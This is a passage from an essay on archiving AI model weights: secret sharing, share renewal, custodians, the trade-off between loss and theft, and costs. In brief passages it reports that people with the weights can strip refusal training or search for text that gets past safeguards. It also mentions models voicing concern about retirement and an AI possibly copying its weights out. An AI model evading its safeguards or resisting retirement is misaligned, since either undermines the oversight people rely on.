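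If each site held two slices, the museum could lose any three sites and still recover the model, and a thief would have to rob five. At the invented rates, the chance of loss would be 0.5% per decade without repairs, and the chance of theft about one in 183 million. A two-terabyte model would need 3.2 terabytes of disk across all sites. Most customers required a larger share of the slices for recovery, which saves disk space but leaves less room for failures.

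According to Cleversafe, the photo company Shutterfly kept nearly 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) on the system. The Register (2014) reported that some 28 petabytes of Cleversafe storage went into use in 2013. IBM bought the company in 2015 (Fortune, 2015) and made its technology part of IBM Cloud Object Storage. These figures cover all of Cleversafe's storage, so some of the data may have been dispersed without AONT-RS. They are still strong evidence that splitting files into slices and rebuilding them works reliably at a far larger scale than any weight archive needs.

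Systems like IBM's, which spread slices of data across nodes, are weak evidence about independent custodians. IBM says that no single node has all of the data, but a node is a machine, and one company may run them all. Customers of IBM's cloud service could spread their slices over several data centres in one area or over three regions, according to SiliconANGLE (2016). This protects against fires and floods, but not against an order to IBM or an IBM administrator with access to every region.

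### Getting the shares to their custodians

Perfect secrecy in the vaults does not protect the archive if a thief records the shares in transit and later breaks the encryption used to send them.

*LINCOS* (Braun, Buchmann and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by using the Tokyo QKD Network. In *quantum key distribution* (QKD), two sites exchange faint light signals to agree on a random key, and an eavesdropper disturbs the signals enough to be detected. The sender then adds the key to the message bit by bit and never reuses the key. No amount of computing can break this *one-time pad*, but the key has to be as long as the message.

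LINCOS used Shamir's scheme with four custodians, any three of whom could rebuild a document. The network generated encryption key at about 40 kilobits a second, so it took 2.3 days to generate enough to send a one-gigabyte share. A two-terabyte share would take almost 13 years. Braun and colleagues calculated that the network could protect at most 158 gigabytes if the archive replaced all shares every two years. They expected rates of one megabit a second within four or five years, which would raise the limit to about four terabytes, enough for two large models.

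Quantum key distribution (QKD) would take less than a hundredth of a second to send a 32-byte encryption key. This is easily fast enough for an archive that encrypts the weights and splits only the key, but the weights are then only as safe as the cipher. Couriers can deliver full shares more cheaply, and losing one drive reveals nothing about the weights if the drives travel separately.

Quantum links also require some trust. Not all of the Tokyo sites were directly connected, so intermediate nodes relayed keys between them. Anyone who controls one of these nodes can read the keys that pass through it, so the network keeps the nodes in vaults.

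The paper's hundred years of protection come from a simulation, in which the record proving that a document had not changed grew to about 500 kilobytes. A laptop-class processor could check that record in ten seconds. Replacing the shares was less satisfactory because the document's owner had to fetch them, rebuild the document, and split it again. On the two-year schedule, this would create a complete readable copy about fifty times in a century. Braun and colleagues planned to let the custodians replace the shares among themselves.

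The table compares the three systems if they had to store a two-terabyte model.

| System | Parts needed to read | Total storage | Time to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| POTSHARDS | 2 of 3, for each of two fragments | 12 TB, plus parity | 8 days |
| AONT-RS, as at the museum | 10 of 16 | 3.2 TB | About 8 hours |
| LINCOS | 3 of 4 | 8 TB | Almost 13 years |

### Dividing a model by its layers

None of these systems was built for AI models, but *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), a paper by researchers at DeepMind, proposed dividing a model itself among several parties. Each party would hold some of the model's layers, and all of the parties would have to cooperate to run it. To estimate how secure this was, the researchers removed part of a trained model and measured how much training it took to restore its performance.

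The difficulty of replacing the missing numbers depended less on how many there were than on what kind they were and where in the model they came from. Similarly, if the cipher protecting an archive's fragments is broken, a thief who can read two thirds of the model may find the last third easy or hard to replace, depending mostly on which parts are missing. Dividing a model by layers makes sense for parties who want to run it together, but an archive doesn't need to run the model, so it can use secret sharing instead.

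### Replacing shares before a thief has enough

Share renewal defends against thieves who collect shares slowly. The custodians add new random numbers to their shares in a way that changes every share but not the secret. In the earlier example, the polynomial 12 + 5*x* + 3*x*² gave five custodians the shares 3, 0, 3, 12 and 10. Its value at *x* = 0 is the secret, 12. The custodians now add a second polynomial, 4*x* + 2*x*², whose value at *x* = 0 is zero.

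| Custodian (*x*) | Old share | 4*x* + 2*x*², remainder | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The new shares lie on 12 + 9*x* + 5*x*², so the secret is still 12. The formula for custodians 1, 2 and 3 gives 3 × 9 − 3 × 16 + 16 = −5, which is the same as 12 when we count in remainders after division by 17. If a thief stole the first two shares before the renewal and the third after it, the formula would give 3 × 3 − 3 × 0 + 16 = 25, which reduces to 8 instead of 12, and the thief would have no way to correct it.

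Nobody should know the whole of 4*x* + 2*x*², since anyone who did could update a stolen share. Each custodian therefore picks a random polynomial with no constant term, calculates its value for each of the five custodians, and sends the other four their values. Each custodian then adds the four values they receive to the one they kept. In the example, the sum of the five polynomials is 4*x* + 2*x*².

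Smith and colleagues point out that in a renewal, every custodian has to send a message to every other. Five custodians exchange 20 messages and seven exchange 42, each as large as a share. If a model were split directly with Shamir's scheme, a renewal among five custodians would move 40 terabytes, eight from each. Sending eight terabytes would take 80 years under the limit RAND suggests for outgoing data, about 100 gigabytes a year. If the custodians split only a 32-byte key, all 20 messages total 640 bytes.

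This is a strong reason to encrypt the weights and split only the key. The ciphertext stays where it is, and the custodians can renew their key shares in an afternoon. Renewal doesn't change the key, so if somebody has already obtained the whole key, the archive has to re-encrypt the weights with a new one.

Renewal works only if the custodians destroy their old shares. If three of them each keep an old card, a thief who finds all three can recover the secret, however many times the custodians have renewed since. The custodians also have to destroy the renewal messages. A thief who has custodian 1's old share, 3, and learns that the messages to that custodian added up to 6 can work out the new share, 9. Deleting a file from a flash drive may leave the data on the chip, so it is safest to destroy the card or drive.

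This makes renewal one of the few routine tasks that could destroy a model. If one dishonest or careless custodian sends out a polynomial with a constant term of 1, the secret changes from 12 to 13, and nobody can recover the 12 once everyone has burnt their old shares. The custodians need to check the new shares before they destroy the old ones.

### Auditing data that custodians can't read

Replicas of the same ciphertext are the easiest to audit because every custodian holds identical bytes. Custodians can check their copies by voting on them, as CLOCKSS nodes do with journals.

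Each custodian holds a different fragment or share, so custodians can't check them by comparing them directly. The simplest remedy is to record hashes when the dealer makes the split. For a two-terabyte share, a list with one hash per megabyte takes up 64 megabytes. An auditor can then ask a custodian for 300 randomly chosen blocks and check them against the list. If 1% of the blocks are missing or damaged, the auditor has a 95% chance of noticing. The auditor should choose different blocks for each custodian, because the same 300 blocks from three custodians' shares would be enough to reconstruct 300 megabytes of the model.

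POTSHARDS can check several archives at once without asking for the data. Each archive reduces a few megabytes to a signature of about four bytes. If one block is the sum of several others, its signature is the sum of theirs, so an archive that has lost its data will probably return a signature that doesn't fit the sum.

The same idea would work for a model split with Shamir's scheme. The fourth share equals the first, minus three times the second, plus three times the third. In the original example, that is 3 − 0 + 9 = 12. If all five custodians multiply the numbers in their shares by the same random factors and add up the results, their totals must follow the same rule. With a 3-of-5 split, if one total is wrong, the auditor can tell whose it is. The totals also reveal one random mixture of the model's weights, which is harmless when there are a trillion of them. The same check would expose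 a short key, because it would reveal a simple multiple of the key.

*Verifiable secret sharing* solves this problem for keys. The dealer publishes a disguised version of the polynomial, which each custodian can check against their own share. In the small example, the dealer could raise 8 to the powers 12, 5 and 3 and publish the remainders after division by 103, which are 81, 14 and 100. Custodian 1 multiplies these three numbers together, divides by 103 and gets a remainder of 100. They then raise 8 to the power of their share and divide by 103 again. The correct share, 3, also leaves a remainder of 100, while a share that somebody has changed to 4 leaves 79.

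In practice, the numbers are so large that nobody knows how to work back from the disguised number (81 in this example) to the original (12). The method also makes bad renewals detectable. A custodian who contributes a polynomial publishes it disguised in the same way, and the first number must be 1, which is 8 to the power of zero. Any other number means the contribution would change the secret.

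The disguise is a form of public-key cryptography, so the simple version would expose the key if somebody found a way to reverse the disguise. AI systems found weaknesses in such cryptography in 2026, so an archive should avoid that risk. Smith and colleagues recommend Pedersen commitments, which add a second random number to each published value. These hide the polynomial even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. If the underlying mathematics fails, a dishonest custodian could pass off a false share, but the published numbers still wouldn't reveal the key.

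### Many hashes and few copies

Checking shares against recorded hashes works only if nobody has tampered with the hashes. The LOCKSS programme designed a service to protect lists of hashes. *Lots of Checksums Keep Stuff Safer* (Taylor, 2019) describes the design, in which many libraries would hold the hashes and poll one another about them, while only a few would hold the content.

The design suits secret weights well, but Taylor acknowledged that it leaves few copies of the content to repair from, and that even a perfect hash is useless if no good copy survives. CLOCKSS was to be the pilot user.

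In April 2019, LOCKSS described the service as designed and in early development. It was probably never finished. LOCKSS's *Stack Components*, which describes the parts of the current software, includes no such service, and LOCKSS's *Release Notes* (2026) for the July test version don't mention one. A weight archive would have little need for it, since a few dozen models split among seven custodians produce only a few hundred whole-file hashes, and the archive can publish those hashes widely.

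### Who could hold the parts

Other AI developers already guard their own weights and have the staff to do it well. They also have the most to gain from a rival's model, and an industry slump could close several of them at once. In a 3-of-5 scheme, one share in a rival's hands is harmless, but two would be uncomfortable because only one more would be needed to recover the weights.

Libraries and universities tend to outlast companies, and they exist to preserve things. Few could defend an unencrypted model against a state, but a card holding a share of the decryption key is much easier to protect, and a library that already runs a rare-books vault could manage that. These institutions' instinct to publish may be a problem, because a librarian who believes the public has a right to an old model might hand over a share in good faith.

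Governments have the best vaults and last the longest, but a government can also force other custodians within its borders to cooperate. Escrow agents, companies that hold a supplier's source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt, have the most relevant experience, since they routinely decide whether the conditions for release have been met. But they are businesses, and can fail or be sold just like the suppliers. A mixture of all four kinds of custodian seems better than five of the best kind, because different kinds would fail or cheat for different reasons.

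Legal orders can reduce the number of shares a government would have to steal. Suppose two of the five custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme are in the same country, and its government orders both to hand over their shares. It then needs only one more from the other three custodians. At the invented rate of 1% per custodian, its chance of stealing one within a decade is 3%, compared with 0.001% for a thief who starts with no shares and needs three. If no country has more than one custodian, a government that obtains one share by legal order still needs two of the other four, and its chance of stealing them is 0.06%.

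Storer and colleagues think that compelling archives to cooperate can be useful. If the owner's index is lost, a court can order all the archives to produce their shares, so that the data can be restored to someone with a legal right to it. But several parties may claim that right to an AI model, including a creditor, a regulator and whoever bought the developer's name.

Custodians may also refuse to provide their shares because they think the model is too dangerous to revive or doubt that the person asking is entitled to it. A refusal has the same effect as a lost share. If each custodian has a 10% chance of losing their share and, separately, a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request, each is unavailable 19% of the time. A 3-of-5 scheme then fails 5.1% of the time instead of 0.86%. Adding two custodians, to make it 3-of-7, reduces the failure rate to 0.37%.

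A split archive is meant to let custodians refuse some requests. If the developer no longer exists, no one has authority over the custodians, and any three of them can in effect decide who gets the model. Their agreement should therefore specify in advance who may request the model, what proof they must provide, and which country's courts will settle disputes.

If seven people hold shares and each stays for ten years, about 70 people will have held one over a century, and any of them could have kept a copy. An institution can appoint successors, but the former holder still knows the share. Renewing the shares at every handover solves this. Smith and colleagues describe a renewal method that can also add or remove custodians, after which an old share can't be combined with the new ones.

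### What happens when people share a key

The internet's naming system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. One key signs the records at the top of the system, called the root zone. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two American sites. Since 2010, ICANN has normally held a public signing ceremony four times a year, with a published script and video.

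Volunteers from around the world take part. At each site, seven have keys to boxes that contain smart cards, and staff need cards from three of the seven to activate a device. Seven other volunteers hold cards that protect the backup, and any five can recover it. The Guardian reported in 2014 that these seven had to send in a yearly photograph of themselves with their key and that day's newspaper. The photograph shows that the holder still has the card, but not that the chip still works.

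The arrangement has lasted 16 years, longer than most AI companies have existed. Volunteers have resigned and been replaced, and one of the original backup holders, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in 2021. The ceremonies continued because there were spare holders. Ordinary equipment caused more trouble than these losses did, and in February 2020 ICANN had to postpone a ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open.

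Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Several posted their box keys to ICANN's staff in tamper-evident bags and watched by video as the staff carried out the ceremony. The threshold was still formally three of seven, but for a while one organisation had both the devices and enough keys to use them. ICANN had good reason to do this, because parts of the internet would have begun to fail if the signatures had expired. A weight archive has no such deadline, so its rules can require custodians to wait for months rather than let anyone gather their shares in one place.

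ICANN can also replace its key, as it did in 2018. An archive can't replace the only key to an encrypted model, so it should allow for more lost shares than ICANN does.

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional society of cryptographers, could not count the votes in its own election. It had divided the decryption key among three trustees and needed all three parts, but one trustee had permanently lost theirs. The society held the election again and changed the rule so that any two trustees would be enough. If each trustee has an independent 10% chance of losing their part, that change cuts the chance of failure from 27% to 2.8%. The loss of model weights would be harder to remedy, because retraining would not produce the same model.

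## How the harms of loss and theft compare as a model ages

Loss and theft are both permanent, so an archive has to decide which would be worse before it can choose a threshold or a number of replicas. As a model ages, theft becomes less harmful because companies publish equally capable models, while the harm of loss declines slowly, if at all.

### What people would lose

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, considers it fairly uncontroversial that researchers need old models, for instance to measure how fast AI is improving. Old test scores survive without the weights, but researchers can't run new tests on a lost model. Historians also need the weights if they want to ask a model questions that its surviving transcripts don't cover. Neither need shrinks much with time, and the historians' probably grows.

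Users' attachment to a model is strong when a company withdraws it, and probably fades as they get used to another. Häggström considers the attachment to GPT-4o misguided, because the model flattered its users and risked reinforcing their prejudices, but accepts that a company has commercial reasons to keep such a model. Archiving the weights doesn't help these users until somebody runs the model, but losing the weights ends their chance of getting it back.

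### Whether stored weights help the model itself

The claim that deleting a model might wrong it is harder to assess, because nobody knows whether models have interests. Anthropic says it is uncertain about this but tries to treat its models with care for "precautionary and prudential reasons". Häggström also favours some precaution and cites the philosopher Anders Sandberg's "Principle of Assuming the Most", under which people in doubt should assume that a system has the richest mental life it might have. Such precaution is easy to defend when storing the weights costs a few hundred dollars a year.

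A later essay, *Model weight preservation*, accepts the precaution but doubts that a stored file does much for a model. If somebody kept your DNA after you died and later used it to create people who led happy lives, you wouldn't have survived as one of them, and their happiness wouldn't make up for anything you suffered. Unlike DNA, weights contain most of a model's psychology. But even if a person in a distant galaxy had both your genes and your psychology, that person's survival wouldn't be yours.

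The answer depends on which thing has the interests. The essay takes several candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers.

| What might have interests | Does one archived replica preserve it? |
|---|---|
| The model as a mathematical object, like a number | Nothing can destroy it, so it needs no archive |
| The model as something that exists while any machine holds it | Yes, though perhaps without what matters in survival |
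| One particular piece of hardware running the model | Only if the archive keeps that hardware |
| A *thread*, the series of machines that handle one conversation | Probably not |

Keeping all the hardware would be far too expensive. The essay reports estimates from three chatbots, which all put the cost of storing one copy below $100 a year and the cost of preserving every machine a million to a hundred million times higher. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence, but the gap is clearly enormous.

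The essay also considers a more hopeful view, that a being survives in whatever it causes to share most of its psychology. Every copy of a model descends from the first one, so on this view the original hardware matters most, and the essay recommends keeping it. An archive could keep it cheaply until it wears out. The essay does not discuss encryption. If a model exists only while some machine holds it, it is unclear whether it still exists when an archive holds only ciphertext, or five shares in five vaults.

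These doubts also affect the hope that preservation will stop models from resisting retirement, because a model may share them and conclude that an archive doesn't save it. Anthropic observed that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expressed sadness that a conversation was ending and a sense that the instance in it dies, which suggests concern for the instance rather than the weights. Claude Opus 3 told its interviewers that it was at peace with retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure "in some form", which doesn't obviously require the exact weights. Anthropic warns that the setting of such interviews can bias the answers.

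Häggström rejects this safety argument for a different reason. He thinks that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have deployed that AI.

The remaining argument for preservation is that it keeps options open. *Model weight preservation* supports generally avoiding irreversible acts, and agrees with thezvi that future models will learn how developers treated earlier ones. If somebody later finds good evidence that models have interests, people will at least still have the archived weights to work with. That is a good reason not to lose the last copy, but a third replica is useful only as insurance against losing the others.

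### What a thief could do

RAND considers it "eminently feasible" for a thief to abuse a stolen model without restrictions. In 2024, it estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture, but might infer it from the structure of the weights. Storing the private documentation in a different vault may therefore hinder a thief less than intended.

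Even the model's built-in safeguards would not help much. People who have the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). When one open model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

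A thief could also mistreat the model, if models can be mistreated. Nobody appears to have published this argument about stolen archives. The closest is thezvi's argument that a person whose mind had been uploaded to a computer would have reason to dislike the idea of publishing weights.

The doubts about preservation make that argument stronger. If the beings that matter are threads, destroying a dormant file harms none of them, because no conversation is under way. A thief could start millions of conversations, retrain the model to suffer or obey, and remove the ability to end conversations, which Anthropic gave some Claude models. People who take models' interests seriously therefore have a reason to want few copies as well as a reason to want more than one.

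### How long a model stays ahead of free ones

Theft does the most harm while a model can do things that no freely available model can. Researchers estimate how long this lead lasts by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then comparing their release dates.

AISI did this for hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

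*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects similar measurements. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests of various abilities, eight of which use questions that aren't public.

| Measurement | Abilities | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
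| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, even by accident. But all the estimates are under a year, and most models stay in service longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and was due to retire 14 months later. It scores 147 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI published for anyone to download in January 2026, scores 148, a tie given the uncertainty in both scores. A thief who wanted general ability could therefore have downloaded a model about as capable for free during the last ten months of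 Sonnet 4.5's service.

The gap is wider for older models. GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and a late version of GPT-4o scored 129. In August 2025, OpenAI made the weights of a model that scores 141 freely available. GPT-4's general ability is therefore no longer a good reason to guard it, though the company may have other reasons.

A few models need protection from theft for longer. AISI says it cannot predict from its results when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. CAISI, its US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The average lag is also a poor guide to when open models will match a model with one unusual skill, or one that its developer used only internally and that outsiders have never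 tested.

The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* in August 2026 that Z.ai was holding back the weights of its next model while it finished safety work. By October, Epoch AI was ranking that model as the best open model at hacking, so the delay was short. If such delays grow or become permanent, archived models will stay unusually dangerous for longer. An archive should therefore compare each model with what people can download, rather than assume that a fixed number of months is enough.

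RAND says that once a developer publishes a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. That is clearly right, but it applies only when the model itself is public. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, a stolen copy of the developer's unpublished model may still contain trade secrets or personal information from the training data.

The security engineer Alec Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, goes further and expects protecting weights to become less important as models improve. He compares protecting weights to failed attempts to control cryptography, copied music and films, and the source code of the Unix operating system. These cases support the view that secrets eventually get out. They don't show that a year or two of secrecy is worthless, and for a model with dangerous abilities, that may be the period when secrecy matters.

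### Promises to publish later

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone furthest among American developers of closed models in publishing its old ones. In March 2024 Musk promised to release Grok-1 within a week, and xAI did so in six days. In February 2025 he said Grok 2 would follow in the coming months. It came out in August, a year after its launch, under a licence that forbids using it to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The download is about 500 gigabytes in 42 files, as xAI's *Grok 2* page explains, so any library could keep one.

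*Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* (Jiang) reported that Musk then promised to open-source Grok 3 within about six months. Asked when that date arrived in February 2026 whether the release was still planned, Musk answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026). In April, the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry still listed the older model as xAI's open release. By early December, xAI had apparently not published Grok 3, about ten months after the promised date.

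OpenAI once managed a shorter delay, publishing part of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model that November. But one schedule kept in 2019 and one date missed in 2026 don't justify relying on a developer's announced schedule. If an archive keeps few copies because it expects thousands of people to download and keep the model within a year, it may have only those few for much longer than planned.

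The custodians could hold the developer to its release date. If they already have the encrypted weights and shares of the key, one of them can upload the file and enough of the others can publish their shares to decrypt it. The contract would need to give them that right and specify who can postpone the release if the model still looks dangerous.

### Few copies at first, more later

Suppose each replica has a 10% chance of failing and a 1% chance of being stolen per decade, spread evenly over the years. These are the same invented figures used before. Suppose also that failures are independent and that the archive replaces failed replicas once a year. The table shows what each additional readable replica changes in one year.

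| Replica added | Fall in chance of loss | Rise in chance of theft | Worth adding if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.04 points | 0.1 points | Theft is less than 10 times as bad as loss |
| Third | 0.011 points | 0.1 points | Loss is more than 9 times as bad as theft |
| Fourth | 0.0001 points | 0.1 points | Loss is more than about 900 times as bad as theft |

If theft is 20 times as bad as loss when a model is new, and loss is 20 times as bad as theft ten years later, the best number of copies rises from one to three. This 400-fold change in relative harm adds only two copies, so ageing alone is a weak argument for keeping seven readable copies.

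An archive that splits its key can instead change how many shares are needed to rebuild it. Using the earlier figures, requiring two of five shares is better than requiring three once theft is less than about eight times as bad as loss. The custodians could start by requiring three, then re-split the key to require two when public models catch up with the archived one.

The archive needs at least two copies of the original, unrounded weights from the first day, because a fire or a faulty script can destroy a new model as easily as an old one. While a model is in service, the servers that run it offer some protection, but they may hold only a rounded version. The risk of loss rises sharply at retirement, when the company clears those servers for newer models. Open models have usually caught up by then, so theft would do less harm, and retirement is a sensible time to add a third copy or bring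 in an outside custodian.

Some abilities remain dangerous even when everybody has them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute about such cases. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, and his company used GLM-5.2 against the OpenAI agents that broke into it. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

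Papadatos has the better argument about publishing a model that is ahead of the others, but that argument is weaker against keeping a third copy in a vault. A criminal who can download GLM-5.3 gains little by stealing a similar model from an archive, however dangerous both are.

Old weights might also help people attack newer models. An attacker who has the weights can search automatically for text that gets past a model's safeguards, and text that works on one model sometimes works on another. If a developer builds each model much like the last, the retired one is useful for developing attacks on its successors, though how useful is uncertain and probably declines with each generation. A developer could measure this before publishing the old weights by using them to attack its current model.

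Waiting also helps because people keep discovering what a model can do. Häggström points out that users were still finding new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. He argues that if a model turns out to be severely dangerous, its developer should delete the weights, since somebody might steal them or an AI might copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve every model. One of his readers suggested keeping such a model offline for a limited time for safety researchers to study, then deleting it. *Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's concern fairly compelling and favours a promise with a safety exception, partly because nobody would believe an absolute one.

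An archive can delete a model's weights only while it knows where every copy is. If the encryption key is split into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, three custodians can make all the encrypted copies unreadable by destroying their shares, provided nobody has kept a spare.

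## What five arrangements would cost for the same archive

Five arrangements cover most of the choices for keeping a model. Applying each to the same two-terabyte file is the simplest way to compare them.

- *Single copy.* The developer keeps one readable copy in a well-guarded vault.
- *Readable replicas.* Five custodians each keep a readable copy and audit one another by polling.
- *Encrypted replicas.* Five custodians each keep the whole ciphertext. Five others each hold a share of the key, and any three shares rebuild it.
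- *Encrypted fragments.* An erasure code splits the ciphertext among five custodians, who also hold the key shares. Any three can recover the model. This is Krawczyk's scheme.
- *Full shares.* Shamir's method splits the weights themselves, without a cipher, and any three of the five shares rebuild them.

The inputs are illustrative, as before. Over a decade, each custodian has a 0.1 chance of losing what they hold and a 0.01 chance of a thief getting it. These events are independent, and nobody repairs any losses. The last column shows what a thief with one custodian's drive could read if the cipher failed.

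| Arrangement | Storage | Chance of loss | Chance of theft | Readable from one drive if the cipher fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 2 TB | 0.1 | 0.01 | Everything, with or without a failure |
| Readable replicas | 10 TB | 0.00001 | 0.049 | Everything, with or without a failure |
| Encrypted replicas | 10 TB | 0.0086 | 0.0000005 | Everything |
| Encrypted fragments | 3.3 TB | 0.0086 | 0.00001 | Up to a third |
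| Full shares | 10 TB | 0.0086 | 0.00001 | Nothing |

The single copy does worse than any of the three split arrangements on both loss and theft. Readable replicas are by far the safest against loss and the worst against theft. They beat encrypted fragments only if loss is about six times as bad as theft, which may be true for an old model with free equivalents but is unlikely for a new one.

The theft figure for encrypted replicas is too low because it assumes the cipher holds. Suppose the cipher has a 0.2% chance of failing within the decade, in line with the invented 2% per century used earlier. The chance that a thief has a ciphertext and can read it is then about 0.0001, which is two hundred times the figure in the table and ten times the figure for full shares. With encrypted fragments, a thief would have the same 0.0001 chance of reading part of the model, but would still need three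 fragments to read all of it.

### Losing the key

Almost all the risk of loss with encrypted replicas comes from the key. The chance that all five ciphertexts fail is 0.001%, while the chance that three or more of the five key shares fail is 0.86%. Keeping three ciphertexts instead of five would save four terabytes and raise the chance of loss only from 0.86% to 0.96%. Keeping all five and adding two key holders, each with a card in a safe, would lower the chance to 0.019% if the threshold stayed at three, a far larger reduction than any number of extra drives could achieve.

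If the custodians check their holdings once a year and replace whatever has failed, the chance of loss over a decade falls from 0.86% to about 0.011% for all three split arrangements. It stays at 10% for the single copy, which nobody can repair.

### When one event hits three custodians

We can now add two more invented risks. In each decade there is a 1% chance that one event, such as a war or the collapse of a shared parent company, destroys everything three custodians hold. There is also a separate 1% chance per decade that one event, such as a flaw in software that all three use, exposes everything they hold to a thief. The single copy has only one custodian, so its figures stay the same. Encrypted replicas have two groups of custodians, and the result depends on which group the event hits.

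| Arrangement | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Readable replicas | 0.00011 | 0.059 |
| Encrypted replicas, three key holders hit | 0.018 | 0.0005 |
| Encrypted replicas, three ciphertext holders hit | 0.0087 | 0.0000006 |
| Encrypted fragments | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Full shares | 0.018 | 0.01 |

The risk of theft changes most. Encrypted fragments and full shares were a thousand times safer than the single copy, but now they are no safer, because the event gives the thief exactly the three parts needed. If the same software flaw could also expose the single copy, its chance of theft would rise to 2%, and splitting would halve the risk instead of cutting it a thousandfold.

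Encrypted replicas now have by far the lowest chance of theft, because a thief who gets the whole key must still find a ciphertext. They also have an advantage on loss if the event hits the ciphertext holders. The other arrangements rank as before on loss, and readable replicas still have the lowest chance of it because two copies survive the event.

An archive can prepare for such an event by changing its threshold and its number of custodians. It needs a threshold of at least four to survive the exposure of three custodians. To survive the loss of three as well, it needs four others to meet that threshold, which makes seven in total. For encrypted fragments, a 4-of-7 split adds two custodians but increases storage only from 3.3 to 3.5 terabytes. With the same two events, it lowers the chance of loss from 1.8% to 0.6% and the chance of theft from 1% to 0.04%.

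### Storage and audits

Amazon's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists the slowest AWS archive service at about $1 per terabyte per month. IBM's *Flexible pricing* offers new customers a flat rate from $10 per terabyte per month, including retrieval. Ordinary AWS storage, which customers can read immediately, cost $23 per terabyte per month in June 2026, according to *Object storage price comparison*. The table converts these to yearly prices.

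| Service | Per terabyte | Single copy, 2 TB | Encrypted fragments, 3.3 TB | The other three, 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, slowest archive | $12 | $24 | $40 | $120 |
| IBM, flat rate | $120 | $240 | $400 | $1,200 |
| AWS, ordinary storage | $276 | $552 | $920 | $2,760 |

AWS designs its archive service for 99.999999999% durability. Taken as a yearly figure, that would mean about a one in ten billion chance of losing a stored object within a decade, a billion times lower than the 0.1 in the tables above, but the two numbers measure different things. Altman and Landau complain that such claims usually come without a substantial explanation or even a clear definition. A durable disk system also doesn't help a customer whose account has closed. LOCKSS points out that data in a commercial cloud survives only as long as somebody pays the bills without interruption, so five cloud accounts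 that depend on the same finance department are not fully independent.

Audits can cost more than storage if the auditor downloads the data. AWS charges about $0.09 per gigabyte sent over the internet, so auditing five full copies costs $900. Four such audits a year would cost $3,600, thirty times the cheapest storage bill. Moving data between two of Amazon's American regions costs $0.02 per gigabyte in an example from AWS's *Amazon S3*, but an audit inside one company's network is a weak check on that company.

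Custodians can avoid nearly all of this cost by hashing the file where it is stored and sending only the result. An auditor who wants to see some of the data can ask for 300 random one-megabyte blocks, which cost about three cents to send. If the data is encrypted, the custodian can rent a computer next to the stored file to do the hashing, but few developers would let a rented computer read their unencrypted weights.

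Repairs differ more between the arrangements. Replacing a lost replica means sending one two-terabyte copy, which costs $180. Replacing a lost fragment means collecting three fragments and sending out a new one, which moves 2.7 terabytes and costs $240. With full shares, the same procedure moves eight terabytes, costs $720, and gives whoever does it access to the readable weights. An archive might do this once or twice in a decade, so exposing the weights matters more than the cost.

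### Guards, staff and key hardware

In Altman and Landau's cost model, a library pays only for the bytes it stores and the bytes it moves. LOCKSS, citing earlier research, says that storage typically accounts for less than half the lifetime cost of preserving digital material, and perhaps even less for small collections. Much of the rest goes to collecting the material, but a weight archive collects each file only once, so its main cost beyond storing and moving data is staff.

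Guarded sites have no standard price, so these figures are assumptions. A readable copy of a leading model needs a guard on duty at all hours. That takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time guard works fewer than 2,000 of them. At $100,000 each, they cost $500,000 a year. A custodian with only ciphertext, a fragment or a full share might need a locked room and ten days of staff time a year, at $1,000 a day. A key holder might need two days.

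| Arrangement | Custodians | Guards and staff per year |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 1 | $500,000 |
| Readable replicas | 5 | $2.5 million |
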